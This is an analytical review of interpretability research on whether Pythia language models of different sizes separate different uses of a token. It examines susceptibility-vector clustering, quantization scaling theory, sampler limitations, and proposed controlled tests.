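Suppose a small network responds to only one mode, on which one use of a token loads at +1 and the other at −1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 4 if they come from different uses and 0 if they come from the same use. Now suppose a larger network responds to that mode and, equally strongly, to ten others, each in its own direction, on which loadings vary with a variance of 1 regardless of the use. The average squared distance becomes 24 between uses and 20 within each. The first mode still separates the uses by the same amount, but typical distances between uses are only about 10 per cent longer than those within them, so a method based on nearest neighbours could easily miss the split.

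Responses can also cancel. In the toy model, a network with χ₂₁ = −χ₂₂ and no response to the third pattern would give the capitalized word the same vector in both contexts, despite responding to the second mode. Some cancellation is unavoidable in real networks. With single-token continuations, there can be as many modes of positive size as tokens in the vocabulary, far more than the entries in a susceptibility vector, so many different combinations of propensities must give the same vector.

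Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger models. They suggest that responses to more modes may have made the groups more diffuse, although harder sampling and noisier distances could also explain the lower count. The theory is therefore consistent with either more clusters or fewer, so we can't test it by counting clusters without an independent measure of the modes.

No such measure exists for real text, because the table would need the true probability of every token after every context, and almost any context of a few hundred tokens occurs at most once. Gordon and colleagues therefore present the link from clusters to modes as a hypothesis. An artificial language with a small enough table would allow a direct test. Researchers could compute its modes exactly, train networks of several sizes on it, and check whether the larger networks respond to more modes and separate more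 uses.

### Quanta and the number of skills

An older theory makes a more definite claim about size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the k-th quantum helps with a fraction of predictions

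p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is now a fixed exponent rather than the label of a mode. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, a network that has learned the first n still pays for all the others. Adding up their frequencies gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α. If each quantum also takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about N/C of them, so the excess loss falls as N^−α.

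Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on six Pythia models, though a seventh, larger model didn't fit the curve. If the exponent is taken literally, a model with a thousand times as many parameters would learn a thousand times as many quanta, but its excess loss would be only about 44 per cent lower. A larger model could therefore learn many new distinctions with little effect on its average loss. The exponent doesn't show how many of them would separate uses of a token, since a new quantum could just as well be a fact about physics.

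Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping predictions with similar gradients, meaning that similar changes to the weights would improve them. This method is closely related to clustering susceptibility vectors. According to Gordon and colleagues, the two would be formally related if the loss surface were nondegenerate, which roughly means that every change to the weights would affect the loss. Most of the gradient clusters contain predictions of a single token, so a token that appeared in several clusters might have several senses.

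The all-or-nothing picture fit an artificial task with 500 subtasks well. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly as their size increased, while the average loss fell smoothly. The picture fit language less well. The Pythia models' losses on individual tokens didn't fall into learned and unlearned groups, and on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues infer that most predictions draw on several quanta. If that is right, there may be no particular size at which a model acquires a given sense of "bank".

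Later work has kept the general idea but questioned much of the detail. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta have to be discovered after training, often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and are usually modeled as independent of one another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the theory to motivate a law that combines model size with the amount of unique training data.

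*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) partly answers the objection about independence. In its version, a network first learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, which is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network has already learned. Among 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When tasks built on one another, changing their relative frequencies could reverse the order. The evidence comes from artificial tasks and from a transformer trained to write numbers as English words, so it doesn't show that large language models learn uses of a token in this way.

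*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation without quanta. It predicts how loss falls with training data from two properties of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. These predictions closely matched the results for networks trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. The paper also cites proofs of the quanta view in several simplified settings, and artificial cases where a power law appears without any power law in the data. A smooth scaling curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning discrete skills.

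On this account, more training data lets a network use clues from further back in the text. That could help it separate two uses of "bank" when the only clue is a paragraph away. But the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so a difference between the small and large ones would need another explanation.

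## Which uses of a token do the smallest models separate?

Baker and colleagues developed their method on a language model with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward networks, so a susceptibility vector has 16 entries. The model uses a version of GPT-2's tokenizer reduced from 50,000 entries to 5,000, and it was trained on a subset of the Pile.

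An appendix about two tokens, "to" and the slash, gives the first evidence that this model separates uses of a token. For each token, a histogram of a single head's susceptibilities has two humps. In scientific papers, the English word "to" forms the positive hump and the LaTeX command forms the negative one, as described earlier. The same first-layer head also has two humps for "to" in program code, where the English word is again on the positive side.

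The head that separates uses of the slash is in the second layer. On Hacker News, a discussion forum, slashes in web addresses typically had positive values, while slashes between alternatives, as in "saving/committing", had negative ones. Slashes in web addresses also had positive values in emails from the energy company Enron. The other group of slashes was much larger there, with values closer to zero, and its typical members were slashes in dates and in internal addresses such as "Kay Mann/Corp/Enron".

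Each histogram covers a single source, so differences between datasets can't explain the humps. The preceding token might explain them for "to", because a backslash comes right before it in `\to`. This explanation works less well for the slash, since many different tokens can come before it in both uses.

Still, this evidence covers only two tokens, and Baker and colleagues don't report how common such humps are. The histograms alone also don't show that the two uses form separate groups of vectors, because the other 15 entries could obscure a gap in one head.

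### How the layout forms during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed all 16 entries together through training. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, a method that maps many-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. They coloured each point by one of eight patterns, such as the start of a word, the end of a word, a number, a bracket or a space.

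At step 900 of about 50,000, the points formed a long, thin body with the colours mostly mixed. Position along the body reflected the average response of all the heads, and this one direction accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance. Between steps 900 and 9,000, word starts moved towards one end and word endings towards the other. By the end of training, the colours formed distinct stripes and the main direction's share had fallen to 95.2 per cent, which left 4.8 per cent for all other directions, about four times their share at step 900.

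Most of the eight patterns depend largely on the token itself, so their stripes show little about different uses of one token. Induction is an exception. An induction token completes an uncommon pair that has already occurred in the text. In "the cat … the cat", the second "cat" is an induction token and the first is not. As the heads that do this kind of copying formed during training, induction tokens moved away from the others, which thickened the body.

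The word "cat" has the same dictionary sense both times, but copying makes the model respond differently to the two occurrences. Copying could also make the model respond the same way to two different senses, as in the invented example of "the Avon bank".

Some of the spacing tokens also left the main body and formed what Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin", which they link to counting spaces. The fin may separate different functional uses of one token, because in this model the same token can be a space between words or a space in a line's indentation. Pythia has separate tokens for runs of spaces, so its tokenizer already makes part of this distinction.

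The layout is broadly similar across training runs. Wang and colleagues compared four models with the same design and training distribution but different starting weights and data order. They report that the same patterns tend to occupy the same regions in all four models, with some differences, and that the layout develops similarly. Baker and colleagues also found that, in all four runs, the second most important direction in the vectors distinguished the heads of the copying circuit.

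However, this agreement concerns eight broad patterns and doesn't show that the two uses of "to" or of the slash would separate again in every run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can also distort long distances and make sparse regions look as dense as crowded ones, so finer claims need a method that works on the vectors themselves.

### How to find clusters without looking at a picture

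Gordon and colleagues developed such a method for Pythia-14M. They started with the vectors of their 780,000 context–token pairs, drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile, and proceeded as follows:

1. Standardize the vectors with the two-step rescaling described earlier.
2. Build a graph in which edges connect each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours.
3. Choose a random pair as the seed and rank the pairs around it by personalized PageRank.
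4. Go down the ranking and cut it at the point where the set above the cut has the lowest conductance.
5. Record the set as a cluster if it passes two checks on its size, remove its members from the pool of possible seeds, and start again from step 3.

The first step removes the direction along which Wang and colleagues' picture is longest.

In the graph, an edge between pairs a and b has the weight

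w(a, b) = exp(−d² / (σ_a σ_b)),

where d is the distance between their vectors and σ_a is the distance from a to its 45th neighbour. If a and b are 1 apart and each has its 45th neighbour at a distance of 2, the weight is exp(−1/4), or 0.78. If all the distances were ten times larger, it would still be 0.78. A loose group of vectors can therefore form a cluster as easily as a tight one, provided its members are close by the standards of their own region.

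Personalized PageRank measures how easily a pair can be reached from the seed. A walker follows edges at random, favoring heavier ones, and jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step. A pair's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. Gordon and colleagues used an approximation that gave about 10,000 pairs a rank above zero, so each search covers only the seed's surroundings.

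Conductance measures how well a set is separated from the rest of the graph:

conductance = weight of edges leaving the set / total degree of the set.

The degree of a point is the sum of its edge weights, so an edge inside the set counts twice, once for each end. If the set has more than half of the graph's total degree, the formula uses the total degree of the remaining points instead. A value near 0 means almost all of the set's connections stay inside it, and random sets score close to 1.

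Two triangles whose edges all have weight 1 are joined by a single edge of weight 0.1. In each triangle, two corners have degree 2 and the third has degree 2.1, for a total of 6.1. Only the joining edge leaves the triangle, so the triangle's conductance is 0.1/6.1, or about 0.02. A set made up of both ends of the joining edge and one more corner is a much worse choice. Four edges of weight 1 leave it, and the remaining points have a total degree of 6, so its conductance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

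Now suppose the seed is a corner that is not on the joining edge. After the seed, the ranking lists the corner on that edge, then the third corner, and then moves to the other triangle. The next table gives the conductance at each possible cut.

| Points above the cut | Weight leaving | Total degree used | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| 3 (the whole triangle) | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.02 |
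| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest value comes after three points, so the algorithm returns the triangle.

In the real data, most early seeds fall in a large, dense mass of vectors with no clear boundary. For these seeds, the best cut comes at the end of the ranking. If the set above the cut includes more than 99 per cent of the ranked pairs, the algorithm records no cluster and removes all the ranked pairs from the pool of seeds. If the set has fewer than 20 members, the algorithm removes only the seed. It stops when less than 0.1 per cent of the pairs remain in the pool. So clusters at the edges of the mass appear mostly in later rounds.

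These rules set no upper limit on a cluster's conductance, so a cluster on the final list isn't necessarily strongly separated. As written, they also remove pairs from the pool of seeds but not from the graph, so a later cluster could overlap an earlier one. Gordon and colleagues, however, describe each pair as belonging to exactly one cluster. They found the results robust to reasonable changes in the settings.

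### Same token, different clusters

The algorithm found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short label for each, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. About half of the clusters match a sparse feature in a somewhat larger Pythia model.

The next table lists the main cases in which uses of one token have separate clusters, along with the sources that the labels mention.

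| Token | Uses with separate clusters | Sources in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | Multiplication; emphasis | Mostly mathematics exercises, code and scientific papers; academic writing |
| `.` | Decimal point; end of a sentence after a variable | Scientific papers; mathematics exercises |
| `/` | Fraction bar; date separator; separator in web addresses and file paths | Mathematical expressions; formatted dates and paths; no source given |
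| `(` | Before a function's argument; before a multiple-choice option | Mathematics exercises for both |
| `$` | Start of a LaTeX formula; end of a LaTeX formula | Scientific papers and Stack Exchange for both |
| `00` | Minutes; hexadecimal byte | Emails and code; code |
| `"` | Opening a quotation; closing a quotation | Various; court opinions, patents and web text |

The clusters for the slash are less tidy than the others. Gordon and colleagues' main text gives one cluster number for the fraction bar, but their full list describes that cluster as the digits after the bar and puts the bar itself in a cluster with the minus sign. The cluster for dates also includes some file paths.

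The full list also has a third cluster for `00`, in the reference codes of medical articles, and another cluster for the asterisks in code comments. It has separate clusters for the full stop in "U.S."

The model separates many uses of a token, but other clusters mix them. One contains full stops used in abbreviations and as decimal points, and another contains slashes and hyphens from web addresses, fractions and compound words. A small cluster of 71 pairs includes both underscores that mark emphasis and underscores that introduce a subscript in LaTeX.

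Different tokens can also share a cluster. The letters h, u, y, o and w share one when they are variables after a multiplication sign. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share another when they follow a subject, and the digits 4 to 7 share a third when they are exponents. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the vectors reflect a token's role as well as its identity. This supports their reading of the same-token splits, because a measure that could only tell tokens apart would not be expected to group "will" with "must".

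But a token's identity still matters. After a multiplication sign, the variables s and t share one cluster and z has another, although all three play the same role as h or u. The algorithm also splits a single use of one token into several clusters, with two for the bracket before a multiple-choice option, three for the bracket after a function name and two for "with" in "associated with". 510 is therefore probably an overcount of the distinct uses that the model separates.

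Gordon and colleagues also checked whether clusters have a single theme. The main text describes a check of 30 random clusters, most of which had one theme for over 90 per cent of their members. However, the appendix has 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters, and they chose only some of these clusters at random. Excluding unclear examples, over 90 per cent fit the theme in seven of the 12 clusters, including all those chosen at random. The lowest share was 56 per cent, for a cluster of capital letters in names, where 15 examples fit the theme, 12 did not and 3 were unclear.

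These scores depend on how broad each theme is. One cluster contains the names in closing HTML tags, such as the `b` in `</b>`, and the letter `b` in citation codes. Its theme is closing tags "or citations", so both count as matches and the score is 93 per cent. The theme of the underscore cluster also combines two uses. A high score means that the theme describes most members of a cluster, but those members may have different uses. The score also doesn't measure how many occurrences of the same use lie outside the cluster.

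### The search for dictionary senses

The separate clusters in these examples correspond to functional uses. None of the 510 labels describes a content word, such as "bank" or "match", whose dictionary senses fall into separate clusters.

The nearest case is "term". One cluster contains it in "long-term" and "short-term", where it refers to a length of time, and another contains it in phrases such as "the n'th term", where it means a member of a sequence. These are separate dictionary senses, but they are probably also different tokens. The tokenizer has one entry for `term`, which is used after a hyphen, and another for the same letters with a space in front.

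"Case", however, has only one cluster, which covers both legal and technical contexts, so occurrences that mean a lawsuit probably share it with occurrences that mean an instance. The words "class" and "return" have clusters for their uses in code, but no label describes their everyday uses. A cluster for months and seasons seems to include "spring", since one of its sampled passages is about "the spring of 2010", but no label describes metal springs.

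The smallest models come closer to separating the uses of grammatical words. "That" has one cluster for when it follows verbs of belief or observation, as in "I think that". It shares other clusters with "which" and "who" for when it starts a relative clause, as in "the book that I read". But another cluster mixes the two uses.

The uses of "to" are even more mixed. The large cluster of prepositions includes "special reference to the need", where "to" is a preposition, and "we have tried to develop", where it introduces a verb. The evaluation counted both as fitting the theme.

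The method would probably miss many dictionary senses of content words, so this result doesn't show that Pythia-14M fails to separate them. Suppose "bank" made up one in every 20,000 tokens. The sample would then contain 39 occurrences, perhaps 20 of them with the same sense. Each of those 20 has 45 neighbours in the graph, but at most 19 can be in the same group, so at least 26 must be outside it. If all the edges had equal weight, the group's conductance would be about 0.58 or higher, however distinctively the network responded to that sense.

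A rare sense could show up in a cluster with other words, since the names of months already share one. For example, "bank" might join "loan" and "mortgage" in one cluster and "river" and "shore" in another. No label describes a cluster of this kind, which is slight evidence against the idea that susceptibilities in Pythia-14M sort words by subject, but the labels are short summaries. Going by their number and average size, the clusters also contain at most 64 per cent of the 780,000 pairs, so many content words may be among the pairs that the algorithm discards.

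The choice of text also matters. The mathematics exercises come from a program that repeats the same phrasings many times. They supply one thirteenth of the pairs, but more than 100 of the 510 labels mention them. Such text contains many regular uses of brackets and operators but rarely uses a word such as "bank" in two senses.

### Use, source or neighbouring token?

Even the splits between functional uses could simply reflect the kind of document, as with the two kinds of asterisk, the decimal point in scientific papers, and the full stop in mathematics exercises.

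It doesn't work for the opening bracket, because both of its uses occur in the mathematics exercises. It also fails for the dollar signs and mostly fails for the quotation marks, since a text with an opening mark normally has a closing one too.

The dollar sign and quotation mark examples also don't always compare uses of a single token. Pythia's tokenizer has separate entries for a dollar sign with and without a space in front, so the opening and closing signs in "where `$x$` is positive" are different tokens. Gordon and colleagues present the two as the same token, but that can only be true where a formula begins without a space, for instance after a bracket. Their comparison of quotation marks explicitly includes several tokens, such as a full stop joined to a closing mark. This also makes the quotation marks weaker evidence about a single token in the comparison with Gaussian noise.

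The preceding token could still explain how a model separates the two uses of the opening bracket. A function's bracket follows the function's name, as in `f(x)`, while an option's bracket follows a double space, so a model could separate them using only one token of context. That would still be a separation by use, since the function name indicates how the bracket is being used, but it would need much less processing than the phrase "computational role" suggests.

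The full list of clusters contains a better test case, the letter `a` in the mathematics exercises. One cluster contains `a` as the label of a multiple-choice option, as in `(a)`, and another contains variable names as function arguments, as in `o(a)`. Both uses come from the same source and follow an opening bracket, so if `a` occurs in both clusters, the model must be using context from before the bracket. The second cluster's label doesn't list its letters, so whether `a` is among them needs checking against the data.

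Differences in predictability and position could also contribute to the separation. After a question and the opening bracket of the first option, `a` is almost certain to come next, while a function's argument could be one of many letters or numbers, so the vectors might reflect how easy the token is to predict. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and loss in the 3-million-parameter model, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea. They also found that susceptibilities rose with the length of the context, most steeply in six of the second-layer heads, so a token's position in the text can affect its vector too.

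A controlled test could use the vectors that Gordon and colleagues already computed. It would compare the distances between vectors from different uses of a token with the distances between vectors from the same use. The occurrences compared would have the same source, the same preceding token, and similar positions and losses. Repeating the test on the nine extra training runs of Pythia-14M would show whether a split comes from the model's design and data or from one particular run.

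## Do larger models separate the same uses, or more of them?

Gordon and colleagues also computed susceptibility vectors for the same 780,000 occurrences in five larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested whether the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M hold together in each larger model, and also searched each larger model for new clusters. The Pythia-14M clusters hold together better than random sets do, but the search found fewer clusters in every larger model than in Pythia-14M. These results are some evidence that groupings persist as models grow, but very weak evidence about whether larger models make finer distinctions.

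### The small model's clusters on larger models' graphs

To check persistence, Gordon and colleagues kept the members of each Pythia-14M cluster fixed and rebuilt the graph with edges between occurrences whose vectors are close in the larger model. They calculated each cluster's conductance on the new graph. A low value means that, in the larger model, the members are still grouped together and separated from other occurrences.

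The reported values were "significantly below 1" in all five larger models, while random sets scored about 1. UMAP plots of the six models also share a broad layout, with spacing tokens apart from the rest in each, but the detailed shapes differ.

Random sets are a weak baseline, though. An average cluster has 976 members, about one in 800 of the sample, so nearly all the neighbours of a random set that size would be outside it. Its conductance would be about 0.999 whatever the model had learned.

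A model's clusters could have conductances well below 1 even if the model doesn't separate any uses. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 opening brackets, 600 before a function's argument and 400 before a multiple-choice option, and a larger model groups them by token alone. Each bracket's neighbours are then a random selection of the other brackets. About 40 per cent of the function brackets' connections lead to option brackets, so the function cluster has a conductance of 0.4, and the option cluster has 0.6.

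A fairer comparison would use random sets of occurrences of the same token. In this example, those sets would also score 0.4 and 0.6, which would show that the clusters' scores come from the token's identity. Gordon and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Without it, the most informative clusters are those that contain only a small share of their token's occurrences. If a cluster contained 50 of 1,000 commas, grouping by token alone would give it a conductance of about 0.95, so a conductance of 0.3 would be good evidence that the larger model separates this use of the comma from its other uses.

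Conductance also rises when a larger model merges clusters, but not when it splits one. Suppose Pythia-14M has one cluster of 1,000 asterisks, and a larger model divides them into two well-separated groups of 500, one for opening italics and one for closing them. No connections leave the original 1,000, so their conductance stays near 0, as it would if the larger model had made no new distinction. If a larger model instead merges two clusters of 500, about half of each cluster's connections lead to the other one, so each has a conductance of about 0.5, still well below 1. The check therefore can't detect a split, and it could count a merger as persistence.

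The conductance scores for Pythia-14M are probably too low, because the algorithm picked each cluster for its low conductance on that model's graph, and part of each low score will be luck. The same cluster would probably score somewhat higher on any other graph, including one from a second Pythia-14M that started from different weights. A rise in conductance between the 14M and 1.4B models therefore doesn't have to mean that the larger model separates those uses less well. Scoring the same clusters on the nine extra training runs of Pythia-14M would show how much of a rise to expect from chance alone.

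### Searching each model afresh

Clusters taken from a small model can't reveal a use that only a large model separates, but searching the large model itself could. Gordon and colleagues ran the same algorithm on all six models. The next table gives the number of clusters in each model, the vector length, and the sampling settings that varied. The number of weights per head, excluding biases, follows from each model's width and number of heads.

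| Model | Vector length | nβ | Steps between draws | Weights per head | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 16,000 | 510 |
| 31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 33,000 | 358 |
| 70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 131,000 | 254 |
| 160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 197,000 | 311 |
| 410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 262,000 | 241 |
| 1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 1,049,000 | 249 |

Larger models have lower cluster counts, which could mean that they separate fewer uses. The lower counts could also partly reflect fewer unnecessary splits, since Pythia-14M has several clusters for some single uses.

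The number of clusters found also depends on how much of the data lies in the large, dense mass of vectors. Each search that starts there removes about 10,000 occurrences from the pool of possible seeds, so 78 such searches would empty the pool if they never overlapped. A slightly larger mass could therefore make the algorithm miss many small clusters because it never tried a seed inside them. The seeds are also random, and Gordon and colleagues don't report how much the count varies when they repeat a search, so the difference between 241 and 249 probably isn't meaningful.

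Gordon and colleagues write that almost all the clusters in the larger models match an interpretable pattern, and that most of these patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The remaining patterns might reveal new distinctions, but the published list of clusters covers only Pythia-14M. The abstract of the version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, mentions only the 510 clusters and no new result on scale.

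A better test for refinement would score the large model's clusters on the small model's graph, which is possible with the existing vectors. If the 1.4B model had split the 1,000 asterisks into two halves, each half would have a conductance near 0 on the 1.4B graph and about 0.5 on the 14M graph, while the full set would score near 0 on both. That result would be hard to explain unless the larger model made a finer distinction. Gordon and colleagues report scores only for the small model's clusters on the larger models' graphs.

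### What the equal-length pairs rule out

Longer vectors are one possible reason for the lower counts, but in two pairs of models, both models have vectors of the same length. One pair is the 31M and 70M models, which both have six layers of eight heads and were sampled with the same nβ. Their main difference in design is that the 70M model is twice as wide. Its count is 254, which is 29 per cent lower than the 31M model's 358.

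The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and the sampling settings are identical. The 1.4B model is twice as wide, but its count is only very slightly higher. In the other pair, the model with twice the width has a much lower count, so there is no consistent effect of size.

Vector length can't explain the drop in clusters between 31M and 70M. Longer vectors don't always come with fewer clusters either, since the 160M model's vectors are almost three times as long as the 70M model's, yet it has 57 more clusters. The 70M model may be unusual. It was also the model that diverged from larger Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Without it, the number of clusters would fall more gradually, from 358 at 31M to 311 at 160M.

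Between 160M and 410M, the vector length and nβ both change, so the drop from 311 to 241 clusters has at least two possible causes besides model size. The sampler alone can have an effect this large. Pythia-14M had 288 clusters with nβ at zero instead of 510, a difference of 222, while the whole range across the six models is 269. Nobody has reported a count for Pythia-14M with nβ at 10, which would be the simplest test of how much the change in nβ matters.

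### Noisy distances, hard sampling and extra modes

Gordon and colleagues suggest that the clusters may be blurrier in larger models because distances between longer vectors are noisier, sampling is harder with more weights, and the models respond to more modes.

A hypothetical example shows how a difference could be harder to detect in longer vectors. The vectors for two uses of a token differ by 2 in five entries and match in the rest, apart from independent noise with a variance of 1 in every entry.

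| | 32 entries | 410 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance, same use | 64 | 820 |
| Mean squared distance, different uses | 84 | 840 |
| Standard deviation of squared distances, same use | 16 | 57 |

The gap between the two uses is 20 in both cases. With 32 entries, the gap is larger than the standard deviation of the distances, but with 410 it is only about a third of the standard deviation, so many of an occurrence's nearest neighbours would come from the other use. The edge weights in the graph adjust for the overall increase in distance, but they can't restore neighbours that noise has pushed out of the nearest 45.

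This holds only if the difference stays confined to five heads. If a larger model spread it over proportionally more heads, longer vectors would not hurt the clustering. One could test whether noise in the extra entries is the problem by keeping a random 32 of the 410 entries in the 1.4B model's vectors and running the clustering again. If it is, the shorter vectors could give more clusters.

Sampling should get harder as heads get bigger. A head has about 16,000 weights in the 14M model and about a million in the 1.4B model, but the sampler takes 400 draws for each. This explanation also doesn't fit the equal-length pairs well. The number of weights per head quadruples both from 31M to 70M and from 410M to 1.4B, but the count falls only between the first pair. Perhaps about 240 clusters are distinct enough to be found even with poor sampling, and the rest were already being missed by 410M,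 but that is an extra assumption.

Researchers could measure the sampling noise directly by computing each vector twice, using two of the four chains each time, and checking how well the results agree. If agreement dropped sharply in the larger models, the counts would reflect the sampler more than the models.

Changing the settings to improve the sampling isn't straightforward. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which studies models trained on simulated physical systems, reports that the step size, γ and nβ must be tuned together to keep the sampler stable, which limits the range of usable settings. The study did not systematically test how much its results depend on these settings.

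Only the third explanation, that extra modes blur the groups, would link lower counts to richer models. But if doubling the width adds modes, the count should have fallen in both equal-length pairs. None of the explanations fits both pairs without further assumptions, and they could all be partly right.

### What sampling does to a billion-parameter model

Pythia-1B, a model that Gordon and colleagues left out, provides more direct evidence about sampling at this scale. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied it at 154 points in its training. They gave it strings of nested brackets and scored whether it predicted the right closing bracket. They tested all 144 of its components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward networks).

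One measure of a component's importance is how far the predictions change when the component is ablated. Another is how steeply the predictions change, on average, as the component's weights move slightly away from their trained values. Changes in the two measures from one measured point in training to the next tended to move together, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for overall loss, weight size and training time. Much of the agreement came from a trend that most components shared.

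In the bracket task, the model predicts which of several tokens comes next, so the task doesn't compare two uses of the same token. The study also computes no susceptibility vectors, but its sampling results are still relevant. Ji and colleagues report that ordinary SGLD chains move each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions. Even with random moves of about a fifth of a weight's typical size, at least one of 256 draws changed the predictions by more than their limits allowed in almost half of the cases they tested.

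The draws behind the Pythia clusters may or may not have gone that far. Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler with their own settings. Their value of γ would let a weight with no effect on the loss vary by about 0.058, so a head whose typical weight is much smaller than that could end up with very different weights. Wider networks usually have smaller individual weights. If that holds across the Pythia models, the same γ lets weights move further relative to their size in the larger models, and the vectors from the 14M and 1.4B models describe slightly different things.

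Tightening the localization might not solve the problem. According to Ji and colleagues, a constraint strong enough to preserve Pythia-1B's predictions makes the draws follow only the prior, which here is plain Gaussian noise. In Pythia-14M, such noise removed the separate clusters for opening and closing quotation marks. So it may be hard to get draws that stay close to the trained network and still reflect its loss surface. A susceptibility computed from wider draws is still a well-defined covariance, but it is harder to interpret as a property of the trained network.

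The study also found that the eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another. Removing all eight changed the predictions far more than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. Over training, the sum of the single heads' steepness measures tracked the sum of the separate effects, but not the effect of removing all eight. A susceptibility vector has a similar limitation, because each entry comes from moving one head by itself. If several heads in a large model separate the same two uses, each entry could differ little between those uses.

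These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, an estimate of how tightly the task constrains each component's weights ranked the components in a similar order to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. This lower figure is hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues had not worked out which components handle brackets in natural text. It still matters here because the cluster evidence comes from natural text.

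In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) computed susceptibilities for a larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Each training example was a pair of whole answers rather than a token, so the results don't address token senses. Each vector had three or fifteen entries, one for the loss on each part of a benchmark. They used the vectors to reweight the training data so that the model would rely less on an answer's length and formatting, and accuracy on the hardest part of the benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points. The same data weights raised accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. This supports the idea that susceptibilities pick up patterns in the data that matter at several sizes, but it doesn't show whether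 the largest model makes finer distinctions.

### Dictionary learning as a remedy

To recover more structure from the larger models, Gordon and colleagues suggest dictionary learning. Clustering puts each occurrence in at most one group. Dictionary learning instead writes each vector as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a shared list:

χ_i ≈ Σ_j c_ij d_j.

Here d_j is an atom, and c_ij is the amount of that atom in occurrence i. A penalty during fitting pushes most of the c_ij to zero. There can be more atoms than entries in each vector.

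This could help if extra modes hide the clusters. If one atom had a coefficient of +1 for multiplication and −1 for emphasis, that coefficient would separate the two kinds of asterisk, however far apart the vectors were for other reasons. This works only if each occurrence involves just a few modes. If every occurrence involved dozens, the penalty would push the method towards patterns that don't match the real ones.

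No published work appears to have tried this on susceptibility vectors. The closest work is *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which applies dictionary learning to gradients, one per training document. It compresses each gradient and scales it to unit length before learning the atoms. It then checks whether documents that share an atom have similar uncompressed gradients, using the average cosine similarity between pairs. This guards against atoms that exist only because of the compression. A similar safeguard for susceptibilities would be to find the atoms with one set of SGLD draws and check them with another.

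The number of atoms would be no better than the number of clusters for measuring how many uses a model separates, because the researcher chooses how many atoms the dictionary has. A dictionary would be more useful for checking whether two particular uses get different atoms in a large model but the same atoms in a small one.

### Comparing two uses of one token inside each model

A direct test would run a controlled comparison of two known uses of a token in every model, like the one suggested for Pythia-14M, instead of searching for clusters. The researcher would label a few hundred occurrences of each use without looking at any model's vectors, then compute every model's vectors for those occurrences. For each occurrence, the researcher would find the nearest neighbours among the other labelled occurrences of the token and measure the share that have the same use.

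With equal numbers of both uses, the share would be about 50 per cent if the model didn't separate them and 100 per cent if it separated them perfectly. Token identity can't raise the share because the token never changes. The share is also comparable between vectors with 32 entries and vectors with 410, although noise could still lower it. If the share for opening and closing italics were 50 per cent in Pythia-14M and 80 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, that would be evidence of refinement. The test would work just as well for dictionary senses, since the researcher could collect as many examples of "bank" as necessary instead of relying on the few in a random sample.

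No published study appears to have used susceptibility vectors to run this test across model sizes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reviews earlier studies of mixed datasets and of single training examples, but describes no comparison of this kind.

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a similar design for a model's internal representations. It labels a word's occurrences by the subject area of the document and asks whether they separate without a trained classifier. It uses the silhouette coefficient, which for one occurrence is

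(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to occurrences with the same label and b the average distance to those with the other label. A value near 1 means clear separation, and 0 means none. Labels based on subject area have a drawback for this purpose, because a model could separate the documents by topic without distinguishing the senses of the word.

The silhouette can also fall as a model responds to more modes. In the earlier example of a network that responds to one mode, the two uses have a silhouette of 1. If the network also responds to ten unrelated modes, the silhouette drops to about 0.09, although the first mode still separates the uses just as cleanly. A classifier fitted to half of the occurrences and tested on the other half could still find that mode. A comparison across sizes should report both the silhouette and the classifier's accuracy, because a model with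 a low silhouette and an accurate classifier still separates the two uses, along with making many other distinctions.

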